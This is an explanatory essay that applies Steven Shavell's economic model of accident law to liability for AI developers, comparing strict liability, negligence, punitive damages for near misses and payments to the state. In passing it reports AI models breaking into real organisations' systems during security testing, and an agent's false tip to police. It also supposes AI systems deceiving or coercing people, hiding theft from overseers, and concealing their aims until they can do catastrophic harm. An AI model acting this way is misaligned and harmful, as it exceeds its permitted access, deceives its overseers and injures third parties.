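# Steven Shavell's accident-law framework applied to liability for advanced AI

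## How Shavell's model judges a liability rule

Accident law determines when someone who suffers harm can make another party pay for it. Economists study those payments mainly as incentives. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent some of it, and perhaps to do less of whatever causes it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, built much of this theory, and legal scholars and economists now use it to argue about who should pay when artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm. For example, *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds that which of several liability rules is best for medical AI depends on the circumstances.

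Shavell holds a doctorate in economics from MIT and moved from Harvard's economics department to its law school in 1980, according to Harvard Law School's profile, *Steven Shavell*. That year, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two liability rules, and the rest of the framework depends on that comparison. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules. A 1986 article dealt with injurers who cannot pay, and the 1987 book *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* brought the theory together. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (journal publication 2020), Shavell (2019) proposed that those who cause harm pay the state instead of the victim.

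### The goal

Shavell judges a liability rule by the total benefit people get from their activities, minus what they spend on precautions and minus the harm from accidents. The best rule maximizes this total. He counts harm at its expected value, which is its size multiplied by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 100 counts as 10.

Fewer accidents are not always better by this standard. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), a plain-language restatement that shares its title with the 1987 book, gives the example of an accident that would cost 100. Without precautions, the accident has a 15 per cent chance of happening. Moderate precautions cost 3 and reduce the probability to 10 per cent, while high precautions cost 6 and reduce it to 8 per cent. Adding the cost of precautions to expected harm gives a total of 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with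 high care. Moderate care is therefore best, although high care would prevent more accidents.

The sum omits several things that many people want from accident law. In the 1980 article, Shavell sets aside who bears the risk of loss, what the legal system costs to run, and how gains and losses are divided between rich and poor. In the 2002 text, he defends the last omission by arguing that taxes and transfers can correct an unwelcome distribution. He also leaves out of that text's analysis the idea that a wrongdoer owes the victim compensation, though he grants that it matters a good deal to people. The model's results are therefore about incentives, and someone who thinks accident law exists chiefly to compensate victims could accept them all and still prefer a different rule.

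### Care, activity and the three basic rules

An injurer can reduce expected harm by raising its care level or lowering its activity level. Its care level is how many precautions, such as slowing down for curves, it takes each time it does something risky. Its activity level is how much of the risky thing it does, such as how many miles it drives. Shavell assumes that, at a given level of care, doubling the miles driven doubles the expected number of accidents.

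In the notation of Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, an injurer engages in its activity *z* times and gets a benefit *b(z)*. Each time, it spends *x* on care and leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants to maximise

*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*.

The optimal care level, *x\**, minimizes *x + p(x)h*. The activity level should then rise as long as one more round is worth more than *x\* + p(x\*)h*, the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains.

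Without liability, the injurer bears neither the harm nor any penalty for it, so it spends nothing on care and continues the activity as long as it gets any benefit.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The injurer therefore bears every cost and receives every benefit that the model counts for society, so the levels of care and activity that are best for the injurer are also best for society. This result follows almost directly from how the model is set up, and it is useful as a contrast with negligence, the other main rule.

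Under negligence, an injurer pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care, which lawyers call due care. If courts set due care at *x\**, an injurer that spends *x\** owes nothing, while one that spends less must pay for all the harm it causes and ends up worse off, so injurers comply. The economist John Prather Brown had shown in 1973 that strict liability and negligence both lead to the right level of care. Shavell's 1980 article, which builds on a discussion by the legal scholar Richard Posner, also compared how much of the activity injurers do under each rule. A careful injurer under negligence doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen despite its care. It therefore continues the activity until another round is worth only *x\** to it, when it should have stopped at *x\* + p(x\*)h*, which includes the expected harm.

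In this example, whose figures are illustrative and not Shavell's, an operator can make up to five runs of some activity, worth 12, 9, 6, 4 and 2 to it in turn. Each run causes expected harm of 10, or 5 if the operator spends 3 on care. Care is worth taking because it lowers a run's total cost to society from 10 to 8. Only the first two runs are worth more than 8, so the best outcome for society is two careful runs.

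| Rule | What a run costs the operator | What the operator does | Value of runs | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 8 | 2 careful runs | 21 | 6 | 10 | gain of 5 |
| Negligence | 3 | 4 careful runs | 31 | 12 | 20 | loss of 1 |
| No liability | 0 | 5 careless runs | 33 | 0 | 50 | loss of 17 |

Strict liability produces the social optimum. Under negligence, the operator also makes the third and fourth runs, because they bring in 6 and 4 and cost it only 3 each. Each costs society 8, so together they reduce social welfare by 6, which is more than the first two runs added. Negligence is still far better than no liability, because it recovers 16 of the 22 points between no liability and the optimum.

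Negligence produces a net loss here because of the numbers chosen. In Shavell's example of the same form, an injurer who should act twice acts three times under negligence, and the social gain falls only from 34 to 30. The size of the defect depends on how much harm remains when everyone is careful. If care cut the operator's expected harm to 0.5 per run instead of 5, a careful run would cost society 3.5, the right number of runs would be four, and the two rules would give the same result. Shavell therefore expects the difference between the rules to matter for activities such as blasting and to matter little for mowing a lawn.

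Courts could in principle close the gap by treating too much activity as negligent, but they rarely do. To decide how many miles a person ought to drive, a court would have to know what the driving was worth to that person and then find out how many miles the person drove. As a partial remedy, Shavell suggests in the 1980 article that courts unable to police activity should generally set due care somewhat above the efficient level, partly because the added expense discourages the activity.

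Shavell points out that the argument applies beyond activity levels. Under negligence, an injurer will neglect anything that reduces risk but that courts leave out of the due-care standard. His example is a firm's research into safety technology. Shavell (2018) later argued against the American doctrine that shields common activities from strict liability however dangerous they are, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. He gives the example of a construction firm with an ageing crane. The firm might replace the crane under strict liability, since it would pay for any accident, but keep it under negligence, knowing that a victim would struggle to prove that the firm needed a newer one.

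When the injurer is a company selling a product, the activity level is its output, and the liability rule affects output through the price. Shavell supposes a product that costs 10 to make, plus 2 for care, and that even with care does expected harm of 3 to strangers. In a competitive market it sells for 15 under strict liability and for 12 under negligence. A customer who values it at 13 buys it only under negligence, although the purchase costs society 15.

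The results differ when the victims are the sellers' own customers. The 1980 article finds that if buyers know how risky each seller's product is, the outcome is efficient even without liability, because buyers add the risk to the price when they compare products. If buyers know only the average risk, sellers will be careful only if they face some form of liability. If buyers misjudge even the average, only strict liability gives the efficient result, and only for losses that money can fully compensate.

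### When victims' behaviour matters too

Victims can often affect the risk too, although the analysis so far has treated them as passive. Pedestrians, for example, choose how carefully to cross a road and how far to walk. Under plain strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have no reason to take care. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who took less than due care bears the loss. With that defence, strict liability and negligence both lead injurers and victims to take proper care.

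Neither rule gets both activity levels right, so Shavell calls the choice one "between the lesser of two evils". Under negligence, drivers drive too much, but pedestrians walk the right amount given the traffic because they bear their own losses. Strict liability with a contributory negligence defence leads drivers to drive the right amount, but pedestrians walk too much because they are sure of compensation.

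Two cases from the 2002 text show how each rule can fail. If injurers and victims both pursue their activities, the injurers' care costs 3, the victims' care costs 2 and expected harm is 6, for a total of 11. If only one group is active, no accident can happen and no care is needed. Suppose injurers value their activity at 35 and victims value theirs at 8. It would be best for the victims to stay away, but under strict liability with the defence they take part because 8 exceeds the 2 they spend on care. Now suppose injurers value their activity at 8 and victims value theirs at 25. The injurers should stay away, but under negligence they take part because 8 exceeds the 3 they spend on care. In each case, society is worse off by 3 than if that group had stayed away.

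Shavell proved in 1980 that a liability rule cannot lead both injurer and victim to choose the right amount of activity if it sets the injurer's payment to the victim using only the loss and how careful each side was. Let *l* be the expected harm and *q* the expected payment at given levels of activity. The injurer chooses the right amount of activity only if it pays for all the harm (*q = l*), and the victim does so only if it bears all the harm (*q = 0*). Both conditions can hold only if the expected harm is zero. The proof covers only payments from injurer to victim, so a payment to the state can avoid the problem.

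Among the ordinary rules, strict liability is better when restraining injurers' activity matters more than restraining victims', and negligence is better in the opposite case. Shavell uses this to explain why the law keeps strict liability for things like explosives and wild animals. In these cases the injurer's activity is distinctive and dangerous, while the victims are going about ordinary life, which nobody wants to discourage. But the model fits actual law only loosely. Negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American and Western European law, and Shavell concedes that his analysis does not explain why, since strict liability comes out better in it at least as often. He looks for the explanation in factors the model omits, above all the social cost of more lawsuits. There was also little evidence on how far liability changes behaviour when Shavell reviewed it in 2002.

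### What the model assumes

These results rely on assumptions about injurers, courts and evidence, and the choice of a liability rule for AI depends largely on which of those assumptions fail.

The parties in the model are rational. They know the risks they create and compare what a court would make them pay with the cost of care. In the basic version they are also risk-neutral, so they treat a 10 per cent chance of owing 100,000 the same as a certain bill of 10,000.

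The model also assumes that courts observe how careful an injurer was and set due care at the right level. This matters most for negligence, because under strict liability a court need not examine the injurer's care. Courts' errors do not simply cancel out. In Shavell's example, moderate care costs 3 and is both the best level and the legal standard, while high care costs 5. Courts misjudge care by one level in either direction a third of the time, and by two levels 5 per cent of the time. Once the risk of a mistaken verdict is included, an injurer expects to pay 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care. It therefore chooses high care, which is more than is socially best. Errors that injurers can foresee may instead lead to too little care, since injurers will not buy a cheap and effective safety device if they know that courts will overlook it.

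Injurers must also be able to pay. A company whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Finally, Shavell assumes that courts trace each harm to whoever caused it, that victims sue, and that damages equal the loss. Holding an injurer liable for more harm than it caused distorts its incentives, particularly under strict liability. Shavell imagines a factory whose smoke does $100,000 of damage to house paint in a town where the sun does another $80,000. If the factory had to pay for both, it would be willing to spend up to $180,000 on a filter that saves the town only $100,000. The same error matters less under negligence, because a factory that has taken due care owes nothing whether or not the court blames it for the sun's damage.

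Harm that escapes liability can reverse the ranking of the two rules. Suppose that victims in the five-run example trace only half of the harm to the operator. Under strict liability, a careful run now costs the operator 5.5 and a careless one costs 5, so it stops taking care, makes three runs and leaves society with a net loss of 3. Under negligence, a careful run still costs it 3 and a careless one costs 5, so it stays careful and the net loss remains 1. Shavell attributes this strength of negligence to the sudden jump in liability when an injurer drops below due care. He adds, crediting the legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan, that the jump may disappear if a negligent injurer owes only for the harm that its negligence caused. In the example, that harm is 5 per run, of which victims trace 2.5. Because care costs 3, the operator would skip it under negligence too, make four careless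 runs and leave a net loss of 9.

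## Choosing between strict liability and negligence for AI developers

Negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Most legal scholars writing on the subject want something stricter, and in 2026 the idea spread beyond law journals. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) links its new popularity to incidents such as an Anthropic agent's false tip to the police about a murder. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) instead proposes a mixture, with different rules for different uses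 of AI and different kinds of harm.

The fullest debate on this question is between two law professors. Gabriel Weil favours strict liability, while Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale defends negligence with qualifications. They disagree about whether courts can judge the decision to release a model, who receives the benefits of AI, and what happens when a developer cannot pay.

### The decision to release a model

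Under negligence, courts tend not to examine what Shavell calls activity level, which for an AI developer includes the decision to release a model. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

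Weil extends the argument in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that some failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. If no reasonable precaution would have stopped the failure, the victim cannot show that the developer neglected one, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Under strict liability the developer would pay anyway, so it would have a reason to delay or cancel a release it could not make safe.

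Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case holding that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also disputes Shavell's view that courts leave drivers' trips alone because they lack the information to judge them. Ramakrishnan thinks courts do so largely because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, and he sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that may turn dangerous. He found no case in which a developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of a teenager, Adam Raine, sued over his suicide.

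The drug case only partly supports Ramakrishnan. Few AI models are like a drug that nobody should take because it does more harm than good to every patient. Shavell is concerned with activity at the margin, such as releasing a useful model three months too early. The pleadings also show only what defendants have argued so far, which may differ from what courts would accept.

Shavell's doubts about whether courts can judge activity levels apply less strongly to model releases than to driving. A developer makes only a few major releases a year and usually leaves a record of how it decided on each, so negligence could plausibly govern those decisions. Negligence would be harder to apply to the rest of a developer's activity level, such as how many copies of a model the developer runs and for how many customers.

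### Proving fault

Even when a developer was careless, a victim may struggle to prove it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls this "an impossible burden" because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

Strict liability removes that burden, and Weil helped design a narrow version of it, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the theft. Under the bill, Weil explains, victims would need to show that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable.

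Ramakrishnan would reach much the same result under a negligence rule. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. Unlike under the Rhode Island bill, a careful developer could still win.

How well any of these rules works depends on the evidence available to the court. Chan models this for AI that acts as a doctor, where the court sees only the medical record, which includes the AI's inputs, warnings and prescriptions and the patient's outcome. If the court can use the record to tell the AI's errors apart from the patient's failure to follow instructions and the natural course of the disease, liability for the AI's errors is efficient. If it can't, a payment large enough to deter those errors also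 insures patients against their own carelessness, and there may be no fully efficient rule. Depending on the record, the best rule may be strict liability, negligence, no liability or something in between. Developers also help design the record, so they can influence the evidence in future lawsuits against them.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

Shavell's 1980 case for strict liability assumes that an injurer receives all the benefits of its activity. Ramakrishnan objects that AI developers receive only some of them, because a general-purpose technology helps many people who pay little or nothing for it. A rule that makes developers bear all the costs will then lead them to develop too little AI.

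Suppose a model's answers to questions about safe doses of a medicine are worth 10 to the public and cause expected harm of 3 through misuse, for a net gain of 7. If the developer earns only 2 from the answers, it will block them under strict liability, because it would owe 3 in expected damages. Under negligence, it will allow them as long as it expects courts to find answering reasonable.

Weil and Shavell both answer that the government should subsidise the benefits and leave strict liability in place. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil points out that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, and adds that letting developers escape the cost of harm is a badly targeted way to reward them. If developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, liability will mostly push them to do that.

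Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough. A general grant would not give the developer in the example a reason to allow medical answers, because it would receive the money whether or not its model gave them. The subsidy would have to pay it at least 1 for allowing those answers, and an agency would need to make similar judgements for countless other uses. This is a strong practical objection, but courts applying a negligence rule would need much of the same information, since they can find the answers reasonable only if they have some idea that the answers are worth more than 3. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts will make mistakes, and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early so that fear of lawsuits does not suppress useful capabilities.

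The objection matters most where the public benefits greatly but the developer earns little, as with free medical information or models released openly for safety research. It matters less where business customers pay for most of the value they receive.

A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary is hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but a court would also have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code does, and defenders need that ability too. He expects courts to draw the line by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

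Market power is another reason strict liability could lead to too little activity. *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, a working paper by Langlais and Li (2024), models a monopoly that sells robots with an autonomous mode and a human-driven mode. The manufacturer is responsible for accidents in autonomous mode, and the user for accidents in human-driven mode. In the model, courts set due care correctly, victims receive full compensation, and nobody is judgment-proof. As in Shavell's model, strict liability and negligence both produce the right level of care.

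The choice of rule affects how many robots the monopoly sells and how much it invests in research that lets them operate autonomously more often. Monopoly pricing already keeps some worthwhile buyers out of the market, and a monopoly that pays for all accidents raises its price further. Holding the manufacturer to negligence instead of strict liability increases both sales and research, whichever rule applies to users. But under some combinations that include negligence, the monopoly may sell too many robots. In the published version, Langlais and Li (2025) conclude that the ranking of the rules depends on the size of the market, but that strict liability for both manufacturer and users never dominates. Their result applies to AI developers only to the extent that those developers can set prices like a monopoly.

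### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A developer with $5 billion of assets can lose no more than $5 billion, whether it causes $10 billion or $200 billion of harm. Such judgment-proof injurers are the subject of Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Negligence can work better than strict liability for them, because under negligence an injurer that takes due care keeps all its assets.

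Ramakrishnan applies this to AI with the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability it has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release may persuade a jury that the developer acted reasonably.

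In a more detailed example, Ramakrishnan supposes a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of harm and a developer with assets of $5 billion. Without safety measures, the risk is 2 per cent. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1 per cent, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 per cent. He does not work out which regime the developer would choose. The calculation below does, assuming that the developer is risk-neutral, that it loses all $5 billion if a court holds it liable, whatever it has spent on safety, and that courts make no mistakes.

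| Safety regime | Total cost to society | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: negligence, advanced regime required | Developer's cost: negligence, comprehensive regime required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000m | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $2,010m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $1,050m | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $400m | $205m | $200m | $200m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Negligence leads to a better result if courts require the advanced regime. The developer then spends $50 million to avoid a total expected cost of $60 million, and society is better off by $960 million.

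If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer returns to the basic one and accepts that it will be negligent. On Ramakrishnan's figures, the incentive from negligence is far too weak to make the developer adopt the comprehensive regime, although he writes that it is a significant incentive to adopt either of the costlier regimes. To influence a developer this small, a court must require less than the best level of care.

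Richer developers take more care under either rule. Under negligence with the comprehensive standard, a developer complies once its assets reach $30 billion. Under strict liability, it takes the same precautions once its assets reach $37.5 billion. Neither threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe, as long as the harm exceeds the developer's assets. The largest technology companies are well above both thresholds, so for them this example gives no reason to prefer negligence. But a larger catastrophe could justify precautions so expensive that even these companies would skip them.

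As in the earlier five-run example, negligence loses its advantage if a careless developer is liable only for the harm its carelessness caused. Half of the catastrophes under the basic regime would also have happened under the advanced one. If the developer were not liable for that half, the basic regime would cost it only $35 million in total, so it would no longer pay $50 million for the advanced one. In practice, a court might be unable to tell which catastrophes due care would have prevented.

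### Punitive damages for near misses

No rule that makes the developer pay only after the catastrophe can get it to spend $200 million on safety, because the developer can always limit its expected cost to $60 million. Weil therefore proposes collecting earlier, through punitive damages in near misses, where an AI system does harm that its developer can afford to pay for, but in a way that suggests the system could easily have done far more harm.

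In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of compensation. A developer that expects such awards has a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, although it could never pay for the catastrophe.

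Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

*N* is the expected harm the developer could not pay for, $2 billion in the example. *C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>* is the plaintiff's compensation as a share of all the payable harm the system was expected to cause. The last term adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the risk of this injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1. If they would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 0.2. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average across all the payable harms. The adjustment is meant to stop developers from reducing what they owe by preventing small accidents that have little to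 do with large ones.

The legal obstacles are considerable. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award large multiples of the compensation. In the clinical trial case, the multiple is 200. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and must make them before seeing the system fail.

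A deeper weakness, which Weil acknowledges, is that the proposal depends on smaller harms leading to lawsuits before any catastrophe. A developer that expects its system to cause either no harm or a catastrophe doesn't expect to pay punitive damages. The most worrying system might be of this kind, since a capable system that hid its aims until it could do great damage would lead to no earlier lawsuits.

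The judgment-proof problem also returns when near misses are rare. Awards of $2 billion make the developer bear the whole risk only if the near miss is certain to happen. If its probability is 10 per cent, the awards must total $20 billion, which a developer with $5 billion cannot pay. That developer could pay enough only if the near miss were at least 40 per cent likely. Weil would therefore also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models.

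Chen and Hua's formal model in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* gives the idea some support. It covers AI products that cause ordinary accidents and may also cause a disaster too large for full liability. In the model, setting liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and increase social welfare, but it cannot achieve full efficiency when developers can do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk.

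### A model bill for strict liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute proposed the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a strict liability law for US states to adopt. The act would declare the development, training and release of a frontier AI model an "abnormally dangerous activity". A developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm that its model caused, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. This rule would settle the dispute about release decisions in Weil's favour, because a victim would not have to identify any precaution that the developer had missed.

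The bill applies to developers that have carried out very large training runs, with a suggested threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Businesses that only use or resell a model would not be liable under the bill. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

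These thresholds leave most everyday harm to existing law, which partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about suppressing useful services. But the bill counts total deaths and injuries across all of a developer's models over twelve months. A chatbot that gives medical advice to hundreds of millions of people could cause 100 deaths in a year while saving many more lives, and its developer would have the incentive Ramakrishnan describes to make it refuse to answer.

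The bill also applies strict liability where developers are least likely to be able to pay, and it requires no insurance. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could recover everything from any one of them, which helps when at least one is rich. The developer with $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example would still choose the basic safety regime. Existing negligence claims would survive, but they would no longer encourage that developer to take more care, because it would lose everything after a catastrophe however careful it had been. The bill does not provide for punitive damages. Weil's clinical trial case, with 100 injuries and $10 million of harm, would fall below the bill's thresholds unless all 100 participants died or the developer's models did further harm within the year.

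## Deciding whether damages should go to victims or to the state

Courts applying either strict liability or negligence award damages to the victim. In his 2020 article on autonomous vehicles, Shavell argues that this is a mistake for some accidents. Under his alternative, strict liability to the state, those who cause harm pay the government for all of it, and victims bear their own losses. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) describes the proposal as effectively a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others.

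### A collision between two vehicles

In the model, all vehicles are fully autonomous, and travellers choose only how safe a vehicle to buy and how many miles to travel. Every accident involves two vehicles whose owners are strangers. Each owner loses *h*, so the accident costs society *2h*.

Shavell sets *h* at $25,000. Traveller A covers 10,000 miles a year and traveller B covers 15,000. Their vehicles come close enough to collide 50 times a year, with a 0.3 per cent chance of an accident each time, so A and B can expect 0.15 accidents a year. If A spends $1,000 more on a safer vehicle, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent and the expected number of accidents falls by 0.025. That saves A and B $625 each, so society saves $1,250, which is more than the $1,000 cost. But without liability A won't buy the safer vehicle, because A's own saving is less than $1,000.

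Mileage has the same problem. Another 1,000 miles by A would cause 0.015 more accidents, costing society $750, of which A would bear $375. Without liability, A will travel those miles if they are worth $400 to him, and society will have a net loss of $350.

In symbols, a traveller gets a benefit *b(y)* from *y* miles and spends *x* on safety. The number of encounters between two vehicles is a constant *k* times the mileage of each, and *q* is the probability that an encounter ends in an accident. If everyone behaves alike, the best levels of safety and mileage, *x\** and *y\**, satisfy two conditions:

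*1 = −k y\*<sup>2</sup> q<sub>1</sub>(x\*, x\*) × 2h*

*b′(y\*) = k y\* q(x\*, x\*) × 2h*

Here *q<sub>1</sub>* is the change, which is negative, in the accident probability when a traveller spends one more dollar on safety. The first condition means that the last dollar spent on safety should reduce expected harm by one dollar. The second means that the last mile should be worth as much to the traveller as the expected harm it causes. Both conditions include the losses of both travellers, *2h*. Without liability, each traveller counts only their own loss, *h*, and so spends too little on safety and travels too much, given what others do.

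Ordinary strict liability does not help, because A and B pay each other $25,000 and the payments cancel. Each is still $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. If both pay the state instead, each bears a $25,000 loss plus a $25,000 payment, which together equal the social cost.

| Rule | Own loss | Damages paid, directly or through a fee | Compensation received | Total cost of an accident to A |
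|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the other traveller | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Manufacturer strictly liable to the other traveller | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Manufacturer liable for fault, vehicle meets the standard | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

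The two travellers together now bear $100,000 for an accident that does $50,000 of harm. Shavell argues that each needs to face the full $50,000 because strangers decide separately, though the total would be excessive if A and B decided jointly. He shows that the best outcome is then an equilibrium, in which no traveller gains by changing their decision while everyone else keeps theirs. He does not show that it is the only equilibrium.

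### Why manufacturer liability falls short

Many legal scholars would make the manufacturers of autonomous vehicles strictly liable. In Shavell's model this has no effect if the damages go to victims. A's manufacturer expects to pay other travellers $375 for every 1,000 miles that A covers, and it recovers the money through a mileage fee. A pays the fee but is compensated for his own losses, so an accident still costs him only $25,000. Liability to victims also gives manufacturers no extra reason to build safe vehicles in the model. Without it, buyers bear their own losses and will pay more for a safer vehicle, which gives manufacturers exactly as strong an incentive as liability would. Strict liability to the state does work, because buyers then pay the fee and also bear their own losses.

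Fault-based liability leads people to buy the safer vehicle but drive it too much. Suppose a manufacturer must compensate the other traveller only if its vehicle is less safe than it should be. If A buys the $30,000 vehicle, which doesn't meet that standard, he pays $3,750 a year in mileage fees and expects to lose $3,750 in accidents. If he buys the $31,000 vehicle, he pays $1,000 more for it but no fees, and expects to lose $3,125, so he buys the safer one. Another 1,000 miles then cost him $312.50 but cost society $625.

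Even the result on safety requires courts to know how safe a vehicle should be. Shavell doubts that they could set a good standard for, say, whether sensors should detect black ice. And if the manufacturer owes damages for fault only to its own customers, as under product liability in his model, safety also falls, because a customer who buys the less safe vehicle gets back in damages what he pays in fees and so saves the $1,000.

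### Accidents that nobody reports

The same reasoning would apply to vehicles with human drivers, but autonomy matters because electronic systems will record the accidents. Shavell writes that it "is not clear" whether the rule should apply more widely, because people would hide other kinds of accident and the gain would often be small. No published work appears to have extended the model to AI in general, but these two reasons can be used to test whether the rule should apply there.

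Two travellers who collide can together save $50,000 by not reporting the collision to the state, and neither gains anything by reporting it. Shavell would therefore require reports from the vehicles' electronic systems. A hosted AI model, which runs on computers that its developer controls, can leave similar records because the developer can log users' requests and the model's actions.

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 give some idea of how well such logs could replace victims' complaints. During hacking exercises, its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*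 (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 logged runs and identified three incidents within a day of starting. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

By searching its logs, Anthropic therefore found harm for which the victims would probably never have sued. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic did not start looking until late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.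 A developer has to look for a break-in and interpret what it finds, whereas a vehicle's sensors can register a collision when it happens.

A developer that owed the state damages for every break-in would have a reason not to look for break-ins, so the state would have to require searches and punish concealment severely. If auditors discovered one in ten hidden incidents, a developer would report an incident only if being caught hiding it cost at least ten times the damages. A judgment-proof developer could not pay that much.

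Outsiders can do some of the checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in the institute's own tests. METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins with access to transcripts and staff. Strict liability also makes the investigators' job easier. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly. That change could matter a great deal in a negligence case, but it would not affect the damages owed under strict liability to the state.

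Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do much worse on this test. The developer normally has no logs of what other people do with its model, so it may never learn that someone used it for fraud. The victim is the most likely to investigate, but has less reason to do so if the damages go to the state.

### Injurers and victims who are different people

Paying damages to the state makes a large difference in vehicle collisions because each traveller is both injurer and victim. If only one side suffers harm, the only defect of ordinary strict liability with a contributory negligence defence is that victims may engage too much in activities that expose them to the risk. Shavell suspects that the benefit of correcting this would often be smaller than the problems caused by concealment.

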